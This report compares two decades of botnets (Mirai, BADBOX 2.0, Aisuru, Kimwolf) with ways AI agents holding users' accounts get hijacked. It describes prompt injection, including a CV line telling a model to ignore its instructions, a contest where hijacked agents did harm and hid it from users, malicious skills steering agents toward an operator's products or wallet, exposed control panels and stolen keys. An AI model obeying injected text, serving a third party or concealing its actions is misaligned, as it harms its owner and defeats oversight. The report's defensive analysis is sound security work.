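# What botnet history teaches about hijacked AI agents that hold user accounts

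## What a botnet is, and what it means to hijack an AI agent

A botnet is a large set of hijacked machines that one operator controls. Each machine, called a bot, runs the operator's software and carries out the operator's commands, normally without its owner knowing. Criminals have run botnets for more than twenty years, at first mostly on personal computers and later also on routers, cameras and television boxes. Police, security companies and internet providers have spent much of that time learning to find botnets, cut them off and clean up after them.

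AI agents may create a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as sending a message or running a command on a computer. Much of its usefulness depends on access to its owner's accounts, and many people now give agents access to their email, files, messaging and payments. These agents often form a fleet, meaning that they share software, a model or a provider, even if they have different owners. A weakness in one agent may therefore exist in many others.

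### The life of a botnet

An operator first has to infect machines with malicious software (malware). The malware may arrive in an infected file, through a flaw in the device, or through a factory password that nobody changed. The Mirai botnet became notorious in 2016 for using such passwords. Some malware, called a worm, copies itself from one machine to the next. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice estimated in *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* that four botnets together included more than three million devices, most of them things like video recorders, web cameras and WiFi routers.

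The operator sends orders to the bots and receives results through a channel called command and control. In the simplest design, every bot contacts a server that the operator runs, so anyone who seizes the server can stop the bots from receiving orders. Sality, a botnet that dates from 2003, had no central server. Its bots passed commands directly to one another, an arrangement the U.S. Department of Justice calls peer-to-peer in *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

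Operators use the machines in different ways. Sality's operator used them to steal cryptocurrency and to attack other computers. The four botnets of March 2026 specialised in denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second. Their operators also sold access to other criminals. One of the four, Kimwolf, ran mainly on Android TV boxes, and DW reports that hackers rented it to make their traffic look as if it came from an ordinary household. Such a service is called a residential proxy.

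Owners seldom discover that their devices belong to a botnet, since an infected camera can keep filming. Outsiders are more likely to find out, either when a target traces the traffic that hit it or when researchers catch the malware in a honeypot, a decoy system they put online to attract attacks.

A takedown targets the operator's control of a botnet. In March 2026 American investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers while Canadian and German police moved against the people behind the botnets. Sality had no central server to seize, so on August 31, 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with law enforcement, ran a sinkhole operation against it. A sinkhole is a server that defenders run and redirect bots to, so that they can count the bots and the operator can no longer reach them. Authorities in four countries acted against Sality's domains as part of the same effort.

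Blocking the attacker's commands leaves the malware on the machines. Cleanup, or remediation, means removing the attacker's control and closing the way in, and someone has to contact the machines' owners to do it. The Sality botnet had been running for 23 years when the Shadowserver Foundation, a private partner in the operation against it, took on part of this work with internet providers and national response teams.

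### An assistant with its owner's keys

Suppose someone has an AI assistant that reads their mail, keeps their calendar and posts for them on social media. A client emails overnight to ask for a later meeting. The assistant checks the calendar, moves the appointment, replies to the client and posts a notice that the owner will be at a trade fair that afternoon. It may do all this after a one-sentence instruction from the owner, or without any instruction.

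The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from five countries, lists the parts of an agent as a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and a planning process. The model works out what to do next and the tools carry it out. An agent also has privileges, meaning permission to use particular systems. In a hijacking, these matter more than how clever the model is.

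Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) lists what OpenClaw, a popular assistant that people run on their own computers, can access: passwords and other login secrets, browser history and cookies, and every file on the system. OpenClaw also remembers conversations from weeks or months before. An assistant connected only to a mailbox and a calendar holds much less, but it still has the owner's contacts, who are used to trusting messages from that address.

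Many services let an owner give an assistant access to an account without sharing the password. A mail company, for example, shows the owner a consent screen that names the assistant and lists what it could do, such as read messages, send them or change the calendar. If the owner clicks "allow", the company issues an access token, a digital key that lets software use the account, usually for limited purposes and a limited time. The owner can cancel the token later, which is called revocation. A thief with a working copy of the token can often do whatever the assistant could.

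The security firm Wiz found that it could access roughly 1.5 million such keys, called tokens, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, anyone with a valid token could read an agent's data, edit or delete its posts and plant malicious instructions. The agent accounts using these tokens belonged to only about 17,000 people, so a count of hijacked agents may be a poor measure of how many people have lost something.

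Owners and companies also tend to grant agents more access than the job needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give as examples a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Products differ in what they let an agent do unsupervised. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* compared OpenClaw with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which typically asks the user before sending an email and blocks bank transfers outright. OpenClaw imposes no such checks once the user has set its goals and permissions.

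### Prompt injection

An AI agent that reads email will read anything a stranger sends. Prompt injection is text in such material that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. The attack works if the model follows that line instead of evaluating it as part of the CV.

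Older software had a version of this problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to send the command and the user's text separately, so that the database can never run the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model processes the owner's request, the system's rules and a stranger's email as one undifferentiated sequence of tokens, the small units of text from which it predicts what comes next.

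Developers label parts of that sequence as the user's text or a tool's output, and they train models to respect the labels, but the labels compete with other cues. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that the representation depends largely on how the text sounds, even when the label contradicts it. In security, a confused deputy is a program with real authority that someone without authority tricks into using it. David C concludes that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness. The practical advice is therefore to limit what the agent can do when the trick succeeds.

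Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports on a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and concealed it from the user. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against the most robust model to 8.5% against the weakest. Newer models do better, though they can still be hijacked. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's own tests of its Opus 5 model, in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers who had 15 attempts still succeeded 2% of the time. Willison (2026), writing about an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, accepts that training has made these attacks much harder but would still not rely on it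 where a mistake could do irreversible damage.

Low success rates are less reassuring when the attacker is building a botnet. Odds of one in two hundred would be poor for a thief who wants one particular mailbox, but a botnet operator can put the same text in front of a million agents and use whichever ones are hijacked. The contest's percentages should not be multiplied by the number of users, because contestants tailored their attacks to set scenarios and real services add their own defences. But agents in a fleet often share a model, so text that works on one copy will probably work on many others.

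### When an agent counts as hijacked

A hijacked agent is a user's own agent, or its stolen access tokens, under an attacker's control. The agent may follow the attacker's instructions because of an injected prompt or a malicious skill (an add-on, often published by a stranger, that gives an agent new instructions or tools). Or the agent may behave normally while the attacker uses its tokens. Krebs on Security (2026) describes control panels that owners had left open to the internet. However good the agent's model was, an intruder could use these panels to copy every credential the agent used and then write to the owner's contacts under the owner's name.

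A faulty assistant can misread an instruction and delete its owner's mail without having been hijacked. A successful injection does not always start a botnet either. If its effect ends with the conversation, a botnet operator cannot use it to control the agent later. The effect can last longer if the agent has memory. Palo Alto Networks points out that an instruction hidden in a forwarded message may still be in the agent's memory a week later.

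Schneier and colleagues divide an attack on an agent into seven stages borrowed from the study of malware, including persistence, command and control, and spread to other victims. They work through two examples from published research, an attack using a calendar invitation and a self-copying email. Both attacks persisted and spread, though the calendar attack spread only to another application. Neither demonstration included command and control, which turns a collection of victims into a botnet.

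### Three meanings of "AI botnet"

The press uses the phrase "AI botnet" for at least three things, and they call for different defences.

Criminals sometimes use AI agents of their own. The Hacker News' *Russian-Speaking Hacker Uses Google Gemini CLI to Control Botnet* (2026) describes how one person, known as "bandcampro", had an AI agent run a botnet of eight dental-clinic computers. The bots were ordinary PCs, and the agent did the operator's administrative work. More broadly, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that attackers are building AI models into their operations to scout targets and sort stolen data. This category also includes a much-disputed warning from Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents could seize the entire internet. Sabin's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026) presents the warning alongside security specialists'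 doubts.

Other writers mean malware that contains a model or calls one as it runs. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote of an "AI-powered botnet" that "scouts, learns and adapts", where older ones waited for instructions. ITPro's *Think DDoS attacks are bad now?* describes a related example, PromptLock, as possibly the first AI-powered ransomware, malware that holds a victim's files for payment. PromptLock generates its malicious scripts with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It is a sample that researchers found and should not be counted as a known attack.

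The phrase can also mean that attackers take over other people's agents. *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) used it this way, reporting that researchers had found nine popular AI platforms vulnerable to an attack that could build a botnet. This report is about users' hijacked agents, and it discusses criminals' own agents and malware that contains a model only for comparison. These categories can overlap in practice. In October 2026, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a malicious agent that was recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency.

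The distinction affects who pays and who can intervene. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that a swarm of attackers' agents faces limits that botnets never did. It needs computing power, which costs money, and if it uses a commercial model, the model provider (the company whose servers run the model) can cut it off. The owner of a hijacked assistant is already paying the bill, so cost largely stops limiting the attacker. If the assistant depends on a model provider, the provider can still cut it off.

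| | Hijacked device | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker takes | Computing power and an internet connection, sometimes also data on the machine | The power to act in the owner's accounts, with the files, memory and contacts that come with it |
| Who owns it | The household or business that bought the device | The user controls the agent, but other companies hold the accounts and often run the model |
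| Who can switch it off | The owner can disconnect or clean the device, and an internet provider can block it. Seizing the control server stops the orders but leaves the malware in place. | The owner or the account company can revoke its tokens. A model provider can stop the model, unless the agent runs an open-weight model on the owner's machine. |

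## How household devices were recruited into botnets

In the early 2000s, worms such as Code Red and Blaster infected PCs through software flaws. PC botnets could be very large. Srizbi had about 400,000 bots and sent more than half of all botnet spam, according to *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017).

PCs slowly became harder to hijack as the few companies that control their most sensitive software learned to deliver security fixes automatically. Meanwhile, households were connecting cameras, routers and video recorders from dozens of manufacturers. Many of these devices had the same factory password on every unit, and many had no automatic updates. Carna, an early botnet of such devices, reached 420,000 bots by using default passwords.

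Attackers later found other ways to take over devices. They used known flaws in devices that nobody had updated, and they allegedly broke into a router maker's update server. Some devices already contained malware when their owners bought them. Most recently, attackers used residential proxy networks to reach devices that a home router should have protected.

### Mirai

Each device infected with Mirai searched the internet for other devices and tried a few factory usernames and passwords from a built-in list. If a login worked, the infected device reported the new one to the operator's server, and a separate program installed Mirai on it. Mirai then shut out competing malware. Restarting the device removed Mirai, but the factory password remained, so another infected device could get in the same way.

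Mirai appeared on August 1, 2016. Within a minute, 834 infected devices were searching for others to infect. Mirai had infected about 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. In this early phase, the number of bots doubled roughly every 75 minutes, more slowly than PC worms such as Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, and Blaster, which doubled every nine. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been the devices' weak processors and connections, inefficient password guessing, or the operator's servers installing the malware too slowly.

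The researchers could reconstruct this growth because they spent seven months monitoring a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses with no ordinary devices behind them. Few people have a reason to contact such an address, so much of the traffic comes from software searching the whole internet. Mirai's search messages also had an accidental signature. A number in each message that is random in ordinary traffic always matched its destination address. The telescope recorded 116.2 billion messages with this match, while chance alone would have produced about 86.

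Those messages came from 55.4 million addresses, but Mirai had far fewer bots. Internet providers regularly give home connections new addresses, so one infected camera can appear under many of them. The researchers therefore counted the devices that were searching at the start of each hour. They also found that the telescope had picked up 96.4% of the addresses in a sample from the September 2016 attack on the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs.

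By hourly count, Mirai had 200,000 to 300,000 bots in September 2016. It peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November, after new versions began to exploit a flaw in the system for remotely managing home routers. Deutsche Telekom, one of the affected companies, automatically updated its customers' routers soon after the attack, which probably explains much of the decline that followed. By late February 2017, about 100,000 bots were left. Some other internet providers seem to have acted as well. On Telefónica Colombia's network, for example, the number of bots fell by 98.5% between September and February.

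The researchers tried to identify the bots using scans in which devices reveal something about their make or model, but could determine a type or maker for only 31.5% of the responses. Most of the devices they identified were security cameras, video recorders and home routers, made by companies including Dahua, Huawei, ZTE and Cisco. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the bots, whereas several of the big PC worms had been concentrated in the United States. Antonakakis and colleagues attribute the mix of devices largely to the market shares and design decisions of a handful of manufacturers.

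Mirai's creators published its source code on a hacking forum on September 30, 2016, and other people soon used it to build new botnets. The 2017 paper "Understanding the Mirai Botnet" found 48 different password lists in 1,028 samples of the malware. It also traced the control servers and sorted them into 33 groups that shared no infrastructure with one another. By mid-October newer botnets had overtaken the original. Their operators competed for the same devices and sometimes attacked one another's servers.

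Newcomers did not have to improve the code to succeed. The biggest of the 33 groups, judging by traffic at one large American internet provider, made no visible changes to its malware, while a group that kept adding passwords ranked only 19th. The code also stayed useful. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) traces Aisuru, a botnet that broke attack records nine years after the release, to the same code.

### BADBOX 2.0

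Some of Mirai's victims could have protected themselves by changing a password, but buyers of BADBOX devices often could not, because the malware was already on the device when they opened the box.

Researchers identified the first BADBOX botnet in 2023. It consisted mainly of Android devices with a backdoor, a hidden way in for attackers. *BADBOX 2.0* (Sell, 2025), written for the security company HUMAN, puts its size at 74,000 devices. It puts the successor botnet at more than a million devices in 222 countries and territories, with the most in Brazil, followed by the United States. The products were off-brand televisions and TV boxes, tablets, phones, projectors and car entertainment systems. HUMAN's researchers believe that several criminal groups took part, some supplying infrastructure and others the software that made money from the devices.

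The FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) describes two routes of infection. Some products had malware on them before they were sold. Others required the buyer to download apps that contained a backdoor during set-up, so buyers installed the malware themselves by following the instructions for a new television box. The FBI's warning signs include a prompt to turn off Google Play Protect, Android's built-in check for harmful apps.

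Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) reports over 10 million devices, far more than HUMAN's estimate. HUMAN published its estimate in March 2025, the FBI wrote of "millions" in June, and Google published its figure in July. The three may have counted different things, so the figures are poor evidence of tenfold growth in four months. Google updated Play Protect to block apps linked to BADBOX. This helps people with certified Android devices, but the infected products ran an open-source version of Android without Google's protections.

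KrebsOnSecurity (2026) found unofficial Android TV boxes on sale at Amazon, Best Buy, Newegg and Walmart for $40 to $400. Sellers often advertised them as a way to watch subscription channels for free. Many came with residential proxy software already installed, which exposed their buyers to the next botnet as well.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

The Chinese security company XLab first described Aisuru in August 2024. It began as a fairly conventional successor to Mirai, made up of home routers, cameras and video recorders with old software or factory settings. According to XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* (2025), one of Aisuru's operators broke into an update server belonging to the router maker Totolink in April 2025. Routers that fetched an update from the server could then become infected, which helped the botnet soon pass 100,000 devices. This account came from an anonymous source, and XLab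 judged it credible after checking it against its own data on the botnet's activity. If it is right, updating a Totolink router that month was riskier than leaving it alone.

The flaw in the update server has since been fixed, but Aisuru stayed at about 300,000 bots. It gained more in August 2025, when American authorities shut down a competitor, Rapper Bot, and left its devices without an operator. Roland Dobbins of the network company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity that the remaining botnets divided them up. He said that even if an owner restarted and cleaned one of these devices, something else would generally infect it within minutes. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* estimated in autumn 2025 that Aisuru had about 500,000 bots, twice as many as four weeks earlier.

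Kimwolf, a version of Aisuru for Android devices, got past the home router. A router normally blocks incoming connections that nothing in the home has requested. Manufacturers and owners had come to rely on this protection, which kept many otherwise defenceless devices reasonably safe.

Residential proxies weakened that protection. The proxy software runs on a device inside the home, such as a phone with a free game on it. The proxy company's paying customers are not supposed to be able to reach the home's other devices, but Kimwolf's operators discovered that some companies did not block this properly. They looked for TV boxes and digital photo frames whose makers had left a factory testing feature switched on. Those devices accepted commands from anyone on the home network without a password.

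KrebsOnSecurity gives the example of a guest who connects a phone to a household's Wi-Fi. An app on the phone contains hidden proxy software, so the household's connection appears for rent on a proxy company's website. The operators of the Kimwolf botnet rent the connection and use it to infect the household's television box and photo frame. Both devices stay infected after the guest leaves, though nobody in the household downloaded anything or changed a setting.

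Often the attackers didn't need a guest to bring proxy software into the home, because the TV box already had it. Synthient, a small security company that tracked Kimwolf through the autumn, bought several of the most commonly infected boxes and found proxy software already running on them. Such a box gave the attackers both a way into the home and a device to infect. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* (2026) reports that a box could be infected within minutes of joining the proxy network. The company also found that 67% of the exposed Android devices available through IPIDEA, then the largest such network, accepted commands without a password.

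Kimwolf grew much faster than its predecessors. Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* puts it at about 800,000 devices by mid-October 2025. Synthient puts it at more than two million by the start of January. A researcher at Lumen, an internet backbone company, told CyberScoop that Kimwolf had reached an "untapped population of bots". Mirai's successors had been competing for the same exposed cameras and routers for nine years, while millions of equally insecure devices were out of their reach behind home routers.

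The totals are uncertain for the same reason as Mirai's. Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week for a botnet that it believed had around two million devices. People also switch their televisions off at night, so a count at any one moment misses some bots. Akamai, which helped with the later takedown, estimates that Aisuru and Kimwolf together had one to four million devices.

Offices were exposed in the same way. Infoblox's *Kimwolf Howls from Inside the Enterprise* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the customers of its cloud security service had looked up internet domains connected with Kimwolf. Infoblox takes this as a sign that proxy software was present on those networks and that Kimwolf had probed them, but not all of these customers necessarily had infected devices.

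### What Synthient's disclosure changed

Benjamin Brundage, the 22-year-old student who founded Synthient, investigated Kimwolf and wrote privately to 11 proxy companies on December 17, 2025 to explain the weakness. He expected that publishing it immediately would lead more criminals to use it, so he wanted to give the companies a few weeks to fix it first.

IPIDEA, the provider Kimwolf had mostly spread through, closed the gap on December 28. Its security officer blamed an old testing module that lacked the normal restrictions. Oxylabs, another large provider, also changed its systems but said it had found no sign that Kimwolf had used its network. Synthient published its findings on January 2, 2026, with a web page where people could check whether an infection had been detected at their home IP address.

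The fix at IPIDEA mattered because Kimwolf could replace lost bots quickly. After someone disabled its control servers, Brundage had watched it recover from almost nothing to two million infected devices in a couple of days. As long as the path through IPIDEA stayed open, cleaning devices home by home could not have kept up with new infections. A few companies narrowed that path within two weeks, without help from device owners.

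The disclosure had a limited benefit. In March, authorities seized the infrastructure of Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and one other botnet. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) wrote at the time that the disclosure had slowed Kimwolf's spread "somewhat". By then several new botnets were using much the same method to compete for the same devices, and JackSkid had also searched for devices inside home networks. It is unclear whether the newer operators learned the method from Synthient's report or from other criminals, who had been using it for months.

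The TV boxes were as vulnerable as before. Synthient advised owners to wipe or destroy them, which few people will do to a box that appears to work. Proxy networks also remained large. CyberScoop reported in July 2026 that IPIDEA, which had been disrupted in January, was back to about 10 million addresses. That figure shows that demand for household connections had survived, though not how many homes Kimwolf's method could still reach.

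### The conditions for mass recruitment

The most obvious condition was that a very large number of devices shared one weakness. The published version of Mirai tried only 62 combinations of username and password, and that was enough to recruit hundreds of thousands of bots. An operator who had to study each camera separately would never have built a botnet of that size. A fleet of AI agents may also share a weakness, and their owners cannot fix it by choosing a better password. But the agents' permissions and connected accounts vary more than the settings of a cheap camera, so the same injected prompt may give an attacker access to a mailbox through one agent and nothing useful through another.

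Old flaws also went unfixed. XLab's list of flaws that Aisuru exploited in 2025 includes several catalogued in 2013. Some of the affected devices will never get a fix, because manufacturers stop supporting products long before households stop using them. A working update system let Deutsche Telekom repair its routers quickly, but attackers can use such a system too, as in the alleged Totolink break-in. Agents hosted by a company are easier to fix, since the company can update the software for every user at once. An assistant that runs on its owner's computer may go without updates, like a router.

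Owners were unlikely to notice an infection. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that most Mirai bots used less than 250 bytes per second when searching for victims, too little to slow a home connection. BADBOX 2.0 ran mostly in the background, and Sell notes that owners could not repair the devices even if they found out. Krebs doubts that most people, including many security experts, could set up a home network to show which device was responsible. A hijacked agent may leave more visible traces, such as a sent message or a changed calendar. But people use assistants to avoid checking every message, and the agents hijacked in the Gray Swan contest hid what they had done.

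The harm from weak devices fell mostly on people who had not made them. Robert Coelho, who has spent years protecting game servers from denial-of-service attacks, told KrebsOnSecurity that withstanding Aisuru required at least a million dollars a month in network capacity. Internet providers had to carry the outgoing traffic, which sometimes slowed the connections of customers with no infected device. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that owners could also come under suspicion for crimes committed through their connection. After the first BADBOX, EFF asked the US Federal Trade Commission to act against the resale of infected TV boxes, according to HUMAN Security's *Satori Perspectives* (2025). Google's lawsuit targeted the people who ran the botnet.

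None of these sources measured what the manufacturers lost. A well-known brand may well have lost some of its reputation, but an anonymous maker of TV boxes can avoid that by changing the name on the case. Zach Edwards of Infoblox, quoted in CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices* (2026), said that security often "takes a back seat to convenience and cost". The large model providers have more to lose, because their customers pay every month and can leave after a serious hijacking. The author of a free skill has no paying customers to lose, and may bear as little of the damage as the maker of an unbranded TV box.

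## How AI agents with user accounts have been hijacked

Much of the public evidence about hijacked agents concerns OpenClaw, an agent that Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project in late 2025. It became very popular at the end of January 2026, the same week it was renamed from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. An owner installs it on a laptop or rented server, connects it to a language model and links the services it should use, such as Gmail, WhatsApp or the code-sharing site GitHub. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, quotes a warning from Steinberger: "Most non-techies should not install this."

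Two features of OpenClaw matter in most of the cases below. It keeps its standing instructions and memories in text files that it can edit and rereads in later sessions. It also accepts skills, which often include code, from a public marketplace called ClawHub. *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026) reports that in early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill there without a code review.

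An attacker can hijack an AI agent that holds user accounts by planting text that it reads, publishing a malicious skill, connecting to a control panel that the owner left open, or copying its stored keys with ordinary malware. Researchers have tested planted text thoroughly but have seldom caught criminals succeeding with it. Criminals have clearly used malicious skills and malware.

### Injected text

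In many demonstrations of prompt injection, researchers sent the malicious text to a chosen victim, for instance in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an attacker could reach many agents without contacting any of them. The attack relies on a known weakness of language models. When a user asks for a software project or a skill by its short name, the model sometimes produces the wrong full address, and different models tend to produce the same wrong one. An attacker who controls that address can choose what the agents read there.

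The researchers tested nine applications, running each set-up 10 or 20 times. They counted an attack as successful if the agent fetched the planted text and then followed its instructions, either by running the attacker's code or by misusing one of the agent's own tools. Attacks succeeded in 20% to 65% of runs on the six coding tools, which included Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, and in 40% to 100% of runs on OpenClaw and two similar assistants. The 40% figure came from OpenClaw with the model GPT-5.4, which fetched the planted text in all ten runs but ran the code in only four.

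This study prompted the headlines about nine hijackable AI platforms, but it did not build a botnet. The botnet is an extrapolation from the fact that many people ask for the same popular project, so one planted page could reach many agents. It is unknown how many real users would have received a wrong address. Spira and colleagues also concentrated on recent, fashionable projects, whose addresses models get wrong more often than those of established ones. Ten runs are also very few, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%.

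The experiment tested models up to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are no longer the newest. Opus 5 resisted nearly all attacks in the tests described earlier, but those results don't show how it would do in this experiment, because the situations differ. An agent has some reason to suspect an odd instruction on a web page. It has less reason to suspect a skill's instructions when its owner has just asked it to install the skill, because following them is part of the task.

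### Malicious skills

Around the start of February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills imitated things people were looking for. Among them, 111 posed as cryptocurrency tools, 57 offered to summarise or download YouTube videos, and 29 had names that were slight misspellings of ClawHub.

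For most of the malicious skills, the documentation listed another program that had to be installed first, and that program was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and which copies passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. By February 16, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

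It is debatable how much of this was the hijacking of agents. Koi describes a user who infects the computer by following the installation instructions, which is an old trick in a new marketplace. If the agent reads and carries out the same instructions, the agent has been fooled instead. Either way, the attacker gets ordinary malware onto the computer, and it can steal the assistant's keys, among other things. One of the few skills outside the main campaign targeted the agent directly. It posed as a weather tool and sent the file containing the assistant's keys to an outside server.

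Later samples look similar. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites. About 86% used a fake required program, and 81% came from two accounts. The paper reports that prompt injection was nearly absent from this collection, but elsewhere it uses a skill with a fake required program as its example of prompt injection, so the line between the two is blurry. The sample clearly lacks skills that work by subtler means, such as quietly changing the agent's goals.

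Estimates of how common malicious skills are differ by a factor of a hundred:

| Who counted | What they examined | Share judged malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, as reported by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills in the platform's first weeks | About 17% |
| Koi | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub, early February 2026 | 12% |
| *MalSkills* (2026) | A collection of about 150,000 skills from seven registries | 0.3% (400 skills) |
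| Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills from two registries, January 2026 | 0.16% (157 skills) |

Part of the gap comes from where the researchers looked. In ClawHub's first weeks, a campaign published hundreds of near-identical skills there, while Liu and colleagues studied two sites that mainly index skills hosted on GitHub. They also set a high standard of proof. A first scan flagged 4,287 skills, which the researchers ran in isolated containers stocked with decoy passwords. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, and two researchers examined each one by hand and confirmed 157. Skills that the first scan missed were never tested, so the true number is probably higher.

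One actor was responsible for 54% of those 157 skills, mostly by imitating well-known brands. This concentration helps defenders, who can remove a large share of the skills by closing a few accounts. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. But the concentration also means that one operator could end up with many victims, as a botnet requires.

None of these studies counted the victims, and download counts are a poor substitute because a download does not prove that an agent ran the skill. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation that catalogues attacks, describes a researcher's demonstration skill that was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. The researcher had exploited weaknesses in a software interface to make the skill look trustworthy.

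ClawHub responded to the first campaigns by screening new skills with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, and a scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Two delivered malware that steals data from Macs. A third contained a file padded to 22 megabytes, too big for many scanners to inspect. ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts.

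The other two skills made the agent work for someone other than its owner. One posed as a financial adviser for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, which would change the advice given by every agent with the skill. Owners would have had trouble noticing because the recommendations were still plausible.

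The last skill had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, and their coordinated activity would look like real demand to outside buyers. Unit 42 calls this "AI botnet activity", and it is among the closest publicly known cases to an agent botnet because many people's agents acted together for one operator. But Unit 42 doesn't report the number of agents or the total losses. Some owners may also have installed the skill to speculate on new tokens, in which case they were victims of fraud and their agents were doing roughly what the owners had asked.

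### Agents left open to the internet

OpenClaw has a control panel that its owner opens in a browser. In the safest set-up, only the owner's computer or private network can reach it. Many people wanted to use their assistant from anywhere, so they put it on a cheap rented server and made the panel reachable from the internet. Cruz, who works at the security company Bitsight, scanned the internet every day from January 27 to February 8, 2026 and found more than 30,000 distinct copies of OpenClaw that anyone could contact.

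Most of these were not necessarily unprotected. OpenClaw required a password or a token from outside visitors, although it accepted a single letter as a password. Earlier versions could run with no password, and Cruz was puzzled to see people still installing one of them after the project had changed its name and removed that option. Some owners had also placed another program between the internet and the assistant, which made every visitor's connection appear to OpenClaw to come from the owner's computer.

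A second count, by the company SecurityScorecard, found 40,214 exposed copies of OpenClaw at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Of these copies, 12,812 had known flaws that could let an attacker take over the machine. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 of the exposed copies to earlier breaches, though those breaches could have happened before the owners installed OpenClaw.

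Attackers were looking for exposed OpenClaw panels. Cruz quotes the operator of a honeypot that imitated one and received its first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection, but "the more sophisticated attackers skipped the AI entirely" and tried to send commands to the software underneath. Even a model that resists every injected instruction can't prevent this kind of attack. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* similarly concludes that the immediate danger is exposed access, not the agents' autonomy.

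This route is the closest to Mirai's, because in both cases people put a weakly protected machine on the public internet, where anyone could find it by scanning. A camera gave Mirai's operators some bandwidth, but an OpenClaw panel may give an intruder access to the owner's mailbox, messages and code.

### Stolen keys

An attacker can also copy an agent's keys without interacting with the agent. Criminals have long used infostealers, malware that searches a computer for passwords and valuable files and sends them to the attacker. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, which tracks such malware, reported an infection in which the stolen files included one user's entire OpenClaw configuration.

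The thief obtained a token for the assistant's control panel and a private key that identifies the user's device to other parts of OpenClaw. The thief also got the soul file, which holds the assistant's standing instructions, and its memory files, which probably held notes on the user's daily activities, private messages and appointments. Hudson Rock warns that the token could let someone connect to the assistant remotely if its panel was reachable from the internet. The company does not report that anyone did so.

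The malware collected files with certain extensions and folder names, and OpenClaw's happened to match, though nobody had designed it to steal from agents. Alon Gal of Hudson Rock told The Hacker News (2026) that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an infostealer that criminals have been able to buy since 2018. Hudson Rock expects infostealer developers to add modules for agents, as they did for the Chrome browser and the messaging app Telegram. If so, criminals who already infect computers in large numbers could collect agents' keys along with the other data they steal, without having to manipulate a model.

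Huntress, another security company, describes infostealers being used together with GhostSocks, which turns an infected computer into a proxy. The thief can then log in to a stolen account through the victim's own connection, which may get past a bank's or email provider's checks for unusual logins.

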